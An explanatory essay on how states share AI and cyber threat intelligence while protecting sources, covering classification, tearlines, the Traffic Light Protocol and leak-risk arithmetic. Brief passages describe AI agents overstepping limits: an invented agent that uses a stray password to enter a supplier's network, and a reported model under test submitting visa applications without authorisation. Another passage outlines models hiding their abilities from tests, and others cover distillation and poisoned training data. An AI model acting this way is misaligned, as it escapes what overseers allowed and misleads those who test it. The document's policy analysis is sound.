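# How states can share sensitive AI and cyber threat information without disclosing specifics

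## Why states withhold threat information and why others need it

Cyber threat information is any information that helps someone detect an attack on a computer system or protect against it. Companies, security researchers and governments all produce it. Intelligence services produce some of the most useful information because they can sometimes watch attackers from the inside. Much of what they learn this way is classified, which means the state restricts its disclosure by law because release could harm its security. States still share some of it with one another, and they have more to share as capable AI systems spread, because attackers can both use and target these systems. States therefore need a way to warn each other of attacks without revealing the details that have to stay secret.

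Other states need the warning because attackers reuse their methods. NIST, the US standards agency, published the *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* in 2016. The guide notes that organisations in the same line of work tend to face attackers who use the same methods against the same kinds of system. Sharing therefore allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase the guide takes from Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security. An organisation that closes a hole in its defences also slows the attack's spread to neighbours who ignored the warning, and attackers who lose a method have to find a new one. NIST wrote mainly for American agencies, but its reasoning also applies to states, with one large exception. A government that hears of a software flaw, unlike a hospital, might want to use it against somebody else.

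### What a threat report contains

In a hypothetical case, State A's intelligence service secretly reads a hacking group's messages. It learns that the group used an AI model to find a flaw in a remote-access program, then broke into the computer systems of two hospitals in State B. State C, whose hospitals run the same program, knows none of this.

| Part of the report | In the invented case | Usually secret? |
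|---|---|---|
| Victim | Two hospitals in State B | Yes; victims fear for their reputation and for their patients' trust |
| Attacker | A group that works for a foreign military | Often; naming the group shows how far State A can see into it |
| Technique | Entry through a remote-access program | Seldom, if the description stays general |
| Indicators | Network addresses and the fingerprint of a file | Sometimes; a victim may find them in its own logs, but some appear only in the group's messages |
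| Vulnerability | The flaw in the program | Yes, at least until the maker has a fix |
| Mitigation | Switching off one feature of the program | Seldom |
| How State A learned of it | It reads the group's messages | Almost always |

An indicator is an observable sign of an attack, a technique is a general method attackers use to reach a goal, and a mitigation is a step that prevents an attack or limits its harm. State C could use these three kinds of information to protect its hospitals without knowing which hospitals the group entered or who reads the group's messages.

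Common technical formats already let states describe a threat without saying how they learned of it. The tests in OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* cover 21 kinds of sharing in STIX, a standard format for threat data. These include indicators, vulnerabilities, threat actors, locations and "courses of action", which are mitigations. None of the 21 is for how the sender learned of the threat. But leaving out sensitive information does not by itself keep it secret, because readers can sometimes infer it from the rest of the report. For example, a careful reader can tell roughly where a flaw is from advice to switch off a single feature.

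### The reasons for secrecy

Intelligence services withhold threat information mainly to protect their sources and methods, which are the people, access and techniques they used to learn it. Suppose that only four members of the invented hacking group knew about the second hospital. If the group saw a warning that mentioned it, they would know to look for the leak among those four. State A would then lose every later report from that source, and those reports may well be worth more than the one it shared.

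Sharing threat information can also expose a state's own weaknesses. Security logs and scan results can reveal what a defender is able to detect. NIST warns of "threat shifting", in which attackers who learn about a defence change their timing, target, resources or method to get round it. A government that reports a break-in at its foreign ministry also reveals which attack got past its defences and how long it went unnoticed.

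Governments also withhold information about software flaws that they want to use themselves. According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), most governments conduct offensive cyber operations, and the United States was among the earliest and most prolific. It relied in part on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Some were so dangerous that hackers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, wanted to tell the maker. Governments have set up procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Canada's counterpart to the NSA, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), decides exclusively by what best protects the security of Canada and Canadians. Under that standard, harm to a foreign hospital that uses the flawed software matters only to the extent that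 it affects Canada.

AI is changing this calculation in opposing ways. Ofonagoro (2026) argues in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that faster discovery of flaws could shrink the stock of exploits that governments depend on. A state gains little by hiding a flaw that others will soon find, which favours disclosure. But the few flaws that remain would become more valuable, and states might guard them more closely.

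Companies hold much of the evidence about attacks and have their own secrets to protect. Disclosure can cost them money, breach their contracts, bring lawsuits and damage their reputation. Anonymity helps, but NIST notes that recipients trust an unnamed source less and cannot tell whether two matching reports come from two observers or from one observer twice. Police and prosecutors withhold information because a premature warning can alert a suspect, spoil evidence for a trial or disrupt an operation to take down a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

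Even a state that wants to share threat information may not be free to do so. Under originator control, a recipient may not pass information on without the consent of the state that supplied it. *Trust and the exchange of EU classified information*, a study of parliamentary scrutiny at the EU police agency Europol, explains that the recipient may not lower the classification either, and so cannot decide for itself whether release would be wise. *Surveillance by intelligence services* calls originator control the dominant principle of international intelligence cooperation. A report that combines material from three states needs consent from all three, and a warning may be out of date by the time the last one agrees.

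The rule appears to have applied in a case from December 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that someone had made a discovery that threatened encryption algorithms in current use. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that Britain had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He said that questions about who made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

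States sometimes withhold information without a good reason. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set uniform rules for classifying US information, acknowledges that the nation's progress depends on the free flow of information, but officials' daily incentives favor withholding it. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing With Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025), which draws on interviews with US and allied officials, found that the penalties for sharing too much are much harsher than those for sharing too little. Officials therefore tend to mark information NOFORN, which bars release to any foreign national, including close allies. One official told Byman that the United States has no information sharing policies, only security policies and exceptions to them. If that is right, some of what states withhold could be shared without harming anyone, and the obstacle is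 the career risk to the official who releases it.

### Why most sharing is between two states

Intelligence services prefer to deal with one partner at a time, mainly for security. The more people who hold a report, Byman notes, the more likely it is to get out through spying, press leaks or accident. To illustrate, suppose each recipient state independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given report. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 2 per cent for one partner, about 10 per cent for five and about 55 per cent for forty. Real partners are not equally careless, and a sender would choose the careful ones first, so the real risk probably starts lower and then rises more steeply. If a report does leak, a sender with only one partner also has a good idea who was responsible.

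Bargaining is another reason states tend to share intelligence bilaterally. Two states can keep a rough account of who has given what, which is much harder among forty. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* lists a lack of reciprocation among the risks of these relationships, along with espionage and over-reliance on a partner's capabilities. A sender can also stop sharing, as the Trump administration did with Ukraine in early 2025. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is the well-known exception to bilateral sharing, but Byman writes that even its members have had regular security problems. Wider forums for cyber threats exist, but states bring less sensitive material to them.

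States can share intelligence without being friends. The Congressional Research Service also reports that US intelligence has had liaison relationships with adversaries on particular issues of mutual concern.

### Three kinds of AI-related event

The term "AI threat" covers different kinds of events. Who did what to whom determines who holds the evidence and why they might withhold it.

The invented hospital case is an AI-enabled attack, meaning that the attacking group uses an AI system. The hospitals can see the intrusion, while the company that runs the AI model may have records of what the group asked it to do. Neither has all the evidence, which is one reason shared evidence on the misuse of AI remains limited.

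An attack on an AI system is an attempt to steal, corrupt or mislead it, such as by tampering with its training data. Distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model, can be a form of theft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounts that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Minimax and Moonshot, of distilling its model Claude through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. In September, the NSA (2026) and two other US agencies issued an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation by China-based companies. Distillation doesn't require a break-in. Its signs are patterns in how customers use a service, and the company that sells the service is the one that sees them.

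AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also do harm that nobody ordered. In another invented example, a firm tells its agent to clear a backlog of failed software tests, and the agent finds a stray password and uses it to enter a foreign supplier's network. To the supplier this looks like an intrusion, and its government might suspect a foreign state. Disclosure would not endanger a spy's access, but the firm has reasons to stay silent because it faces embarrassment and liability. Yet a quick admission could prevent a diplomatic quarrel.

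### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

AI has made sharing more urgent by shortening the time in which a warning is useful. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from statistics on the disclosure and exploitation of software flaws that AI is measurably changing the pace of both. The leaders of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies had raised the same concern three months earlier in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement of 22 June.

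The signatories expected frontier AI models, the most capable ones, to exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They added that adversaries were already using AI, and that it lowered the barriers for malicious actors and shortened the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it.

Their advice to business leaders came in five parts:

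- limit unnecessary access and outside connections;
- install security fixes faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer get support;
- restrict who can reach critical systems;
- rehearse the response to a breach on the assumption that one will occur.

They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. The signatories conceded that none of the five actions was new.

The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies named no attacker, incident, AI model or indicator in their statement, and they did not explain why they expected a timescale of months rather than years. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement "light on details" and connected it to official concern about models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security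 Centre, was a little more specific and pointed to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. Officials gave Axios a fuller explanation, saying that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models was part of the reason for the urgency. Axios reported that these models had closed the gap sooner than intelligence agencies had anticipated.

The statement may have been enough for the executives it addressed, since a board can move money and staff based on general advice. A foreign government's cyber defence agency could do much less with it, because its analysts would still not know which systems to fix first or what to search for in their logs. The statement closes by describing the signatories' own partnership as "deep and transparent", so the five governments presumably share more of the underlying evidence with each other than the three pages gave everyone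 else.

### What an exchange must achieve

An exchange of threat information improves on a public warning only if the recipient can act on it, the source stays safe, and the sender has reason to keep sharing.

Whether a recipient can act on threat information depends as much on the recipient as on the information. According to NIST, outside information is valuable to an organisation only to the extent that the organisation is equipped to use it. A classified marking can keep the information from the technicians who would install the fix. Too much information can also overwhelm a recipient. Byman quotes Stephen Lander, a former head of Britain's Security Service, as saying that some countries collect haystacks and others only needles, and that a needle collector who receives a haystack may be swamped.

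The encryption warning of December 2026 is a harder case, because recipients had a mitigation but little means of judging how urgent it was. The NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but did not describe the discoveries. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that resists quantum computers. For a day, recipients could not tell whether the warning concerned a theoretical attack that Anthropic had just published. Whitehouse said that it did not. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still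 advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

The agencies' silence protected the discovery, but protecting the source conflicted with giving recipients enough information to act. Nearly every detail that would have helped a foreign defender rank this threat against others would also have helped an attacker look for the flaw. Careful writing can ease this conflict in some cases, for instance through a tearline, the part of a classified report that the recipient can detach and release more widely, but it cannot help when the useful detail is itself the secret.

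A sender's reasons to keep sharing are the easiest to overlook because they show only over time. Each time a state shares, it uses staff time and takes some risk, while the benefit goes mostly to others. It will keep sharing if it gets useful reports back, if recipients tell it which of its warnings stopped an attack, or if it values the relationship for other reasons. If its warning appears in a newspaper the following week, it will probably send less next time, and it does not have to tell anyone.

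## Deciding what may be shared and with whom

A state that fears a leak can divide a report into parts and decide who may receive each one. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, worked out a way to do this for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. Several of these institutes met as an international network in November 2024 and agreed to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr tried to define what would be appropriate for the British and American institutes, which have more direct access to information than the others because they are in the same countries as leading AI companies.

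### Two questions and three tiers

Thurnherr asks two questions about information that would be beneficial to share because it would build trust between institutes, help them do more work or bring them closer to agreement about risk. The first is whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material, such as a company's trade secrets. The second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or could endanger national security, for instance by making misuse easier. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information. If either is yes, the institute should not share it with the network, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, officials have to decide case by case.

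Her three tiers follow from those answers:

- "No Brainers" are safe to share by default. They include definitions of an AI incident, standards for evaluating models and managing risk, software for running tests, and lessons on how to build up an institute.
- The "Gray Area" holds preliminary research, risk estimates, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, detailed evaluation methods, and test results that the institute shares after a model's release.
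- "High Trust" information covers cyber incidents at AI companies, test results that the institute would share before a model's release, access to unreleased models, and proprietary information such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The same test result therefore moves from High Trust to the Gray Area on the day the company releases the model, which is why each sorting decision needs a date.

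Thurnherr gives proprietary information so much weight because a company whose secrets get out may stop cooperating. She expected this concern to fade if the institutes gained the power to compel disclosure. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill.

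In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Thurnherr's scheme has a gap here because neither of its questions covers this reason, which would apply even if Britain never leaked anything. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story recounted in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

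### Sorting a threat report

Thurnherr wrote about the work of safety institutes, and a warning about an attack raises further problems. It may reveal sources and methods, another state may have originator control over part of it, and it loses value by the hour. A state could adapt her questions as follows:

1. Split the report into its parts and note who supplied each one. Ask any outside supplier for consent straight away, since this takes longest.
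2. Remove whatever no recipient could act on.
3. For each remaining part, ask whether a leak would help an attacker or a rival, and whether the part would show how the state learned of it.
4. Read the surviving parts together, because two harmless facts can give away a third.
5. Choose the widest audience for which the answers are acceptable, and name the event, such as the release of a fix, that will reopen the decision.

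In the invented hospital case, State A would remove the names of the two hospitals at step 2. The general technique would pass step 3, as would a file fingerprint that the victims could have found in their own logs. Network addresses that appear only in the hacking group's messages would fail step 3, because sharing them would expose the source.

Going through these steps for every report would be slow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field of AI security, recommends that sharing systems put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. It also recommends precise definitions of what is in and out of scope, access tiers, and limits on how recipients may use what they receive. If the participating states agree on these beforehand, an official on night duty can release a routine indicator without consulting a lawyer, and senior staff can spend their time on the difficult reports.

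### Hard cases

Any scheme that restricts information by the harm a leak could do has trouble with mitigations that reveal the flaw they fix. State A's advice to switch off one feature of the remote-access program contains no trade secrets, but it hints at where the flaw is, so Thurnherr's rule would place it under High Trust. But the advice protects only the hospitals that receive it, and hospitals everywhere run the program. State A could report the flaw to the program's maker and wait for a fix, which would leave the hospitals exposed in the meantime. Or it could give broader advice, such as taking the whole program off the public internet, which would hide the flaw but leave every hospital without remote access.

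The choice between narrow and broad advice depends largely on who already knows about the flaw. If several groups are exploiting it, secrecy protects very little and State A should publish the narrow advice. If only one group has it and uses it sparingly, the broad advice is probably better. Waiting for the fix only postpones the problem, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed.

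Evaluation methods are difficult to share for a different reason. To learn whether a model could help with a cyber attack, testers have to draw out that ability, and a full account of how they did so could also guide someone who wants to misuse the model. Thurnherr puts detailed methods in the Gray Area because sharing them would let more institutes run their own tests. An institute can share the scoring rules and testing software with everyone, but keep the prompts and techniques that drew out the dangerous behaviour to itself or share them with only one ally. Institutes without the prompts and techniques cannot repeat the test and have to take the result on trust. Thurnherr warns separately of a research "monoculture", and several institutes that all rely on one institute's test would miss the same things it misses.

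Some test material cannot be split into a sensitive part and a part that is safe to share. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that institutes will want to exchange datasets of potentially dangerous responses from AI models, and that they will need secure systems to do it. The institutes cannot make such a dataset harmless without removing the content the recipient wants, but they can restrict who holds it.

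Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies look like the easiest High Trust item to make less specific. Thurnherr worries that a detailed report would expose weaknesses that thieves could use to steal a model, but she allows that a less detailed one might be shareable. Anthropic published a report of roughly this kind in October 2026. It confirmed several incidents in which the company's models had used outside systems without authorisation, but did not name the systems. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, recounts that a State Department official did name one. A model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, and the department processed none of them. An abstract report keeps details secret only if everyone else who knows them withholds them too. The official's disclosure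 did little harm, since the department had its own reasons to reassure people that nobody had compromised its systems.

### Raising protection as a model becomes more dangerous

Thurnherr sorts test results by when the institute shares them. An earlier proposal, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), sorted them by how dangerous the model was becoming. At the time, developers often disclosed what a model could do only on the day they released it, and Pistillo and Stix wanted governments to find out sooner.

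Pistillo and Stix start from a dangerous capability and work backwards to the simpler skills a model would need first. They compare this to burglary, where a thief who empties a vault must be able to pick locks, which in turn takes a steady hand and some knowledge of how locks work. They call such skills precursory capabilities and arrange them in zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their AI example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the earliest zone, the model can reason about itself. Further on, it can hide its abilities during a test, and close to the red line it can do so under strong oversight.

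Under the proposal, a developer would tell its national safety institute about each precursory capability as soon as internal tests found it. The institute would protect the information more strictly the closer the capability was to the red line, and would classify it if necessary. It would also alert foreign institutes that could protect the information well enough. Pistillo and Stix argued that most of the necessary arrangements already existed. The European Union has agreements with Britain and the United States on protecting each other's classified information, and American officials mark documents "REL TO" followed by the foreign recipients who may see them. Pistillo and Stix imagined a "REL TO AISI" marking for cleared staff at the institutes.

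Sharing early news carries little risk, so the scheme could let partners prepare while the capability was still harmless. But fewer partners would receive the warnings as they became more urgent. An institute without cleared staff would hear about the early skills but perhaps never about the dangerous capability they lead to. Classification would also bring in the career incentives to withhold information that Byman found among American officials. And the zones only work if researchers can tell the order in which skills develop. Pistillo and Stix offered their sequence of skills leading to scheming as an illustration, not a complete list.

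They hoped to see a sharing framework in place before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but progress was slower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (late 2025) gave one company half marks for its plans to inform governments and other companies, because the plans used phrases like "may" and "aim to".

The United States then adopted part of the idea for its own use. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to advanced models before their public release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners got it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive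 Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order uses a single threshold, whereas Pistillo and Stix wanted a series of zones, and it covers only cyber abilities. Because the measuring process is classified, an ally could learn that a model has crossed the threshold without learning what that means.

Restrictions on access to AI models have tightened faster than warnings about them have spread. US authorities blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on national security grounds, then partly lifted the block (Deccan Chronicle, *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026). More than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American, received access in late June (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Bilateral agreements between allies are the nearest counterpart to the international alerts that Pistillo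 and Stix wanted. In October, Britain and Canada promised to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

### Which information for which audience

The table applies the sorting procedure to seven kinds of information and three audiences. Its entries are starting points for a cautious sender, and a particular report may justify a different answer.

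| Information | Close allies | Wide forum | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of an attack | Yes | Yes, without the victim or the suspected attacker | Sometimes, to prevent a dangerous misreading |
| Technique | Yes, in detail | Yes, in general terms | As for the wide forum |
| Indicator | Yes, unless it points to the source | Only what victims could have found in their own logs | Rarely; the rival may be the attacker |
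| Mitigation | Yes | Yes, if it is broad or a fix exists | As for the wide forum |
| Vulnerability | Those who run the affected system, after its maker knows | After a fix | After a fix |
| Test result | Yes, with the company's consent before release | A summary, after release | As for the wide forum |
| Model access | Limited and supervised | The public version | The public version, where the law allows |

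The rival's column is mostly the same as the wide forum's because a sender should assume that whatever it tells fifty states will reach its rivals, who may be members themselves. The two columns differ only on whether to share the fact of an attack. If a company's AI agent strays into a rival state's network, the sender may have good reason to tell only that state.

States can share the fact that a flaw exists much more widely than the details of the flaw. In June 2026 the press reported that an AI model had found vulnerabilities in classified American government systems (for example, iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*). A foreign government could conclude from this that it should check its own systems, but an attacker learned nothing about where to look. States can also share mitigations widely, especially as tools. *The Malicious Use of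 Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned that competition between states may hinder the release of defensive measures, but cited as counterexamples CyberChef and Assemblyline, security tools that British and Canadian signals intelligence agencies made public.

Access to a model can be partial. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes a range from full public download to models that only a few developers know exist, with downloads that withhold some components and access over the internet in between. A partner that queries a model on the developer's servers can test it without being able to copy its weights. In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos 5 to assess its cyber abilities, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).

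### When an abstract report is worth more

The choice of audience and the choice of detail depend on each other, as this invented example shows. A detailed report is worth 3 units to each state that receives it, but a leak would do the sender 150 units of harm. An abstract version is worth only 1 unit to each recipient, but a leak would do only 2 units of harm. The sender can choose between five allies, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking, and a forum of fifty states, each with a 5 per cent chance.

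If *n* states receive a report worth *b* to each, every one of them leaks with probability *p*, and a leak costs *c*, the net value is

*nb* − *c*[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one state leaks. That chance is about 4.9 per cent for the five allies, so the detailed report is worth 15 − 150 × 0.049, or about 7.65. It is about 92 per cent for the forum, so the detailed report is worth 150 − 150 × 0.923, or about 11.5.

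| Recipients | Chance of any leak | Detailed report | Abstract report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five allies, 1% each | 4.9% | 7.65 | 4.9 |
| Fifty states, 5% each | 92.3% | 11.5 | 48.2 |
| Five states, 5% each | 22.6% | −18.9 | 4.5 |
| Fifty states, 1% each | 39.5% | 90.8 | 49.2 |

The detailed report is better for the allies, and the abstract one is much better for the forum. The lower two rows separate the effect of the number of recipients from the effect of their carelessness. Fifty states should still get the detailed report if they are as careful as the allies, but even five should not if they are as careless as the forum. In this model the benefit grows with every recipient, while the sender's loss from a leak is counted only once. The forum should get the abstract report because each member has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, and the detailed one would be better if that chance were below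 about 2.2 per cent. The allies are close to their own threshold, and should get the abstract version if each one's chance of leaking rises above about 1.4 per cent.

These results assume that every recipient benefits equally, that a leak does the same damage whoever causes it, and that recipients keep the benefit even if the report gets out. They also assume that the sender values its allies' gains as much as its own losses, which is generous. If it valued those gains at less than about 73 per cent of their worth, it would send only the abstract report, even to the five allies.

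The model also treats leaks as independent, and real ones may not be. If each of the fifty states still has a 5 per cent chance of leaking but they all leak together or not at all, perhaps because they use the same insecure software, the chance of any leak falls from 92 per cent to 5 per cent. The detailed report is then worth 142.5, against 49.9 for the abstract one. A shared weakness that adds to the existing risk instead favours the abstract report, and it hurts the small group most. If the allies exchange reports through a common server that has a 10 per cent chance of a breach, their chance of a leak rises to about 14 per cent. The detailed report is then worth −6.6, and they too should get the abstract version.

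The sender can give different versions to different states. If it sends the detailed report to the five allies and the abstract one to fifty other states, and leaks are independent, the total is about 55.8, compared with about 53.1 if all 55 receive the abstract report and 26 if all receive the detailed one. Even if the abstract report were worth only 0.05 to each of the fifty states, sending it would be slightly better than sending them nothing.

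## Rewriting a classified report for release

A state that writes versions of a report for different audiences usually starts from a classified report meant for its own officials, who wanted to know who attacked whom and how sure the analysts were. A foreign defender wants to know what to check and what to change. Deleting the sensitive lines is therefore not enough, because the remaining text may not include that information.

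In an invented case, State D's air force uses an AI image classifier to sort vehicles in drone footage into military and civilian. An informant in State E's intelligence service reveals that State E tampered with the training data so that the classifier mistakes certain armoured vehicles for civilian ones. State D's engineers find 900 altered images among the two million in the data, all from a company that labels pictures for several armed forces. State F, an ally, supplies a list of the company's other customers.

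### From the classified report to the released text

The writer in State D could work through seven steps:

1. Identify the defensive action. Other armed forces should check the images they bought and retest their classifiers on images from another supplier. This step comes first because it shows which details are worth an argument with the security office.
2. Remove what points to the source. That includes anything only an insider could know, such as State E's name for the operation. Claims about what State E intended should go too, since nobody learns an intention by inspecting pictures.
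3. Generalise time, place and victim. "On 14 March" becomes "in the first half of the year", and the air force becomes "a military user". The writer should stop widening a detail once it no longer points to anyone.
4. Check the text against what is already public. A detail that newspapers have printed needs little protection, although official confirmation can still add something. A recent story on a similar subject may also mislead readers about what the warning refers to.
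5. Obtain the originator's consent. If State D warns exactly the companies' customers on State F's list, it reveals that it has the list. State F therefore has to agree to the choice of recipients as well as to the wording.
6. Mark how far the text may travel.
7. Record the exact text, the date, the recipients and the reason for each omission, and keep that record classified.

The engineers' search helps to hide the informant, because State D can truthfully say that an inspection found altered images. A routine audit could check about 1,540 images at random, which would give it an even chance of finding an altered one. But finding all 900 within a week would suggest that someone had told the engineers where to look.

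### Tearlines and foreign disclosure review

The US Director of National Intelligence set rules for writing releasable versions of classified reports in Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012). A tearline gives the substance of a more sensitive report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational details. Agencies are to write tearlines for the broadest possible readership and, where they can, at a lower classification than the original, so a tearline can still be secret. The main advantage is that an analyst who knows the source can write the tearline along with the report, so nobody has to write it in a hurry later. States have given similarly bare warnings of planned terrorist attacks even to rivals.

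A foreign disclosure officer reviews classified material before it goes abroad. Intelligence Community Directive 403, *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (2013), distinguishes disclosure, in which a foreign official sees or hears the information, from release, in which the official keeps a copy. Both must serve American security and foreign policy, and officials must expect an identifiable benefit to the United States. A warning that protects only a foreign hospital meets that test if officials count goodwill or future reports in return as a benefit.

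A sender can show a partner some material without letting it keep a copy. State D could show State F's analysts the altered images in a secure room and let them take away only the file fingerprints. The United States uses the marking "DISPLAY ONLY" for material that foreigners may see but not keep, and "REL TO" for material they may keep. A third marking, RELIDO, lets a designated disclosure official decide on release without consulting the originator, which saves time when a warning is urgent.

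### The Traffic Light Protocol

Many cyber defenders use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels, to show how widely a text may be shared. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol and published version 2.0 in August 2022.

| Label | Who may receive the text | Use in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people in a meeting | A call about a second company that State D suspects |
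| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | File fingerprints for an allied air force |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A warning that a national cyber agency may pass to defence contractors |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Advice on how to audit images bought from outside |
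| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public warning |

A recipient who wants to share a text more widely than its label allows must ask the source. States should be careful with plain AMBER, because FIRST counts a national team's stakeholders and constituents among its clients. If a state sends an AMBER warning to fifty national teams that each serve 200 organisations, the label could allow it to reach 10,000 organisations. FIRST also says that TLP is not a formal classification scheme. Only trust and the fear of exclusion enforce its colours, and a text that is still classified needs its legal marking whatever its colour.

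### One incident at three levels of detail

State D might write these three invented versions, each of which adds to the one before:

- Public: "An attacker has tampered with images sold for training military classifiers. Check where your images came from and retest your classifier on images from another source."
- Wide forum: "The altered images show vehicles. They came from an outside labelling company in the first half of the year and make a classifier take military vehicles for civilian ones."
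- Close allies: the company's name, the number of the delivery, and the fingerprints of the 900 files.

Suppose a recipient holds the same data as State D and has time to examine 100 images closely. If a share *q* of the images is altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered image is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>100</sup>. The extra detail helps because the recipient then knows where to draw the sample.

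| Version | Images to sample from | Chance of finding an altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 2,000,000 | 4% |
| Wide forum | 200,000 | 36% |
| Close allies | 20,000 | 99% |

These figures assume that the examiner recognises an altered image, which may be optimistic. The allies have little need to sample because a computer can compare fingerprints in minutes, though a fingerprint won't match a file that State E has since changed. The public version still has some value because its readers can retest a classifier on independent images without finding the altered ones. But a general test may contain too few of the affected vehicles to show the problem. Testers with the forum version know to include more military vehicles and count how many the classifier labels as civilian.

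State E also learns more from each successive version. It learns from the public version that somebody has noticed tampering, but if it has run several such operations, it cannot tell which one was noticed. The forum version identifies the operation, so State E will probably change its route. Other hostile states learn from it that a military classifier had this blind spot, so State D should retrain its own model before it sends the text. The allied version would do the most damage if State E obtained it. If State E altered 1,000 images and the list has 900, it can work out from the missing 100 which alterations State D's engineers failed to detect.

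A nervous official might rewrite the public version as: "Malicious actors may seek to affect data used in some AI systems. Organisations should remain vigilant." This vaguer version protects the informant no better, and no recipient could act on it. One way to test a draft is to try to name someone in the recipient's organisation who would do something different after reading it. For the public version, that is whoever buys the images or tests the classifier. The writer could name nobody for the vaguer version, which recipients must still spend time reading and which may lead them to take the next warning less seriously.

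### How harmless releases can reveal a secret

State D will probably say more about the incident later, and each new statement can help State E identify State D's informant. Suppose that 500 people in State E's service knew something about its operations against AI systems. State D reveals in separate texts that the tampering began in spring, that it went through a labelling company, and that the attackers had considered a second company. Of the 500 people, 100 knew the first fact, 50 knew the second, and 50 knew the third. Each text alone leaves State E with at least 50 suspects. But if knowing one fact made a person no more or less likely to know the others, State E should expect only about one person besides the informant to have known all three (499 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1).

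Real facts overlap, so the pool shrinks more slowly. For example, people who worked with the labelling company probably also knew when the work began. But if each fact does halve the pool, nine yes-or-no facts are enough to pick out one person among 512. It is safest to choose a small set of releasable facts at the start and keep repeating it, because repeating a fact doesn't narrow the pool any further. The record from step 7 makes this possible, provided it also includes what allies and individual officials have said.

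Omissions can also reveal sensitive information. If State D always gives the month of an attack except when doing so would endanger a source, State E can infer from a missing month that there is a source to look for. State D can prevent this by leaving the month out of every warning, which makes the warnings only slightly less useful to recipients. A reader who obtains two versions of a report can also learn what the sender considered sensitive by comparing them.

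### The encryption warning of December 2026

Outside experts tried to draw such inferences when the United States and Britain urged a faster switch to new encryption without publishing the reason. Much of the internet relies on two older families of encryption, RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so NIST has approved post-quantum algorithms that use different mathematics. Organisations were already slowly moving to them.

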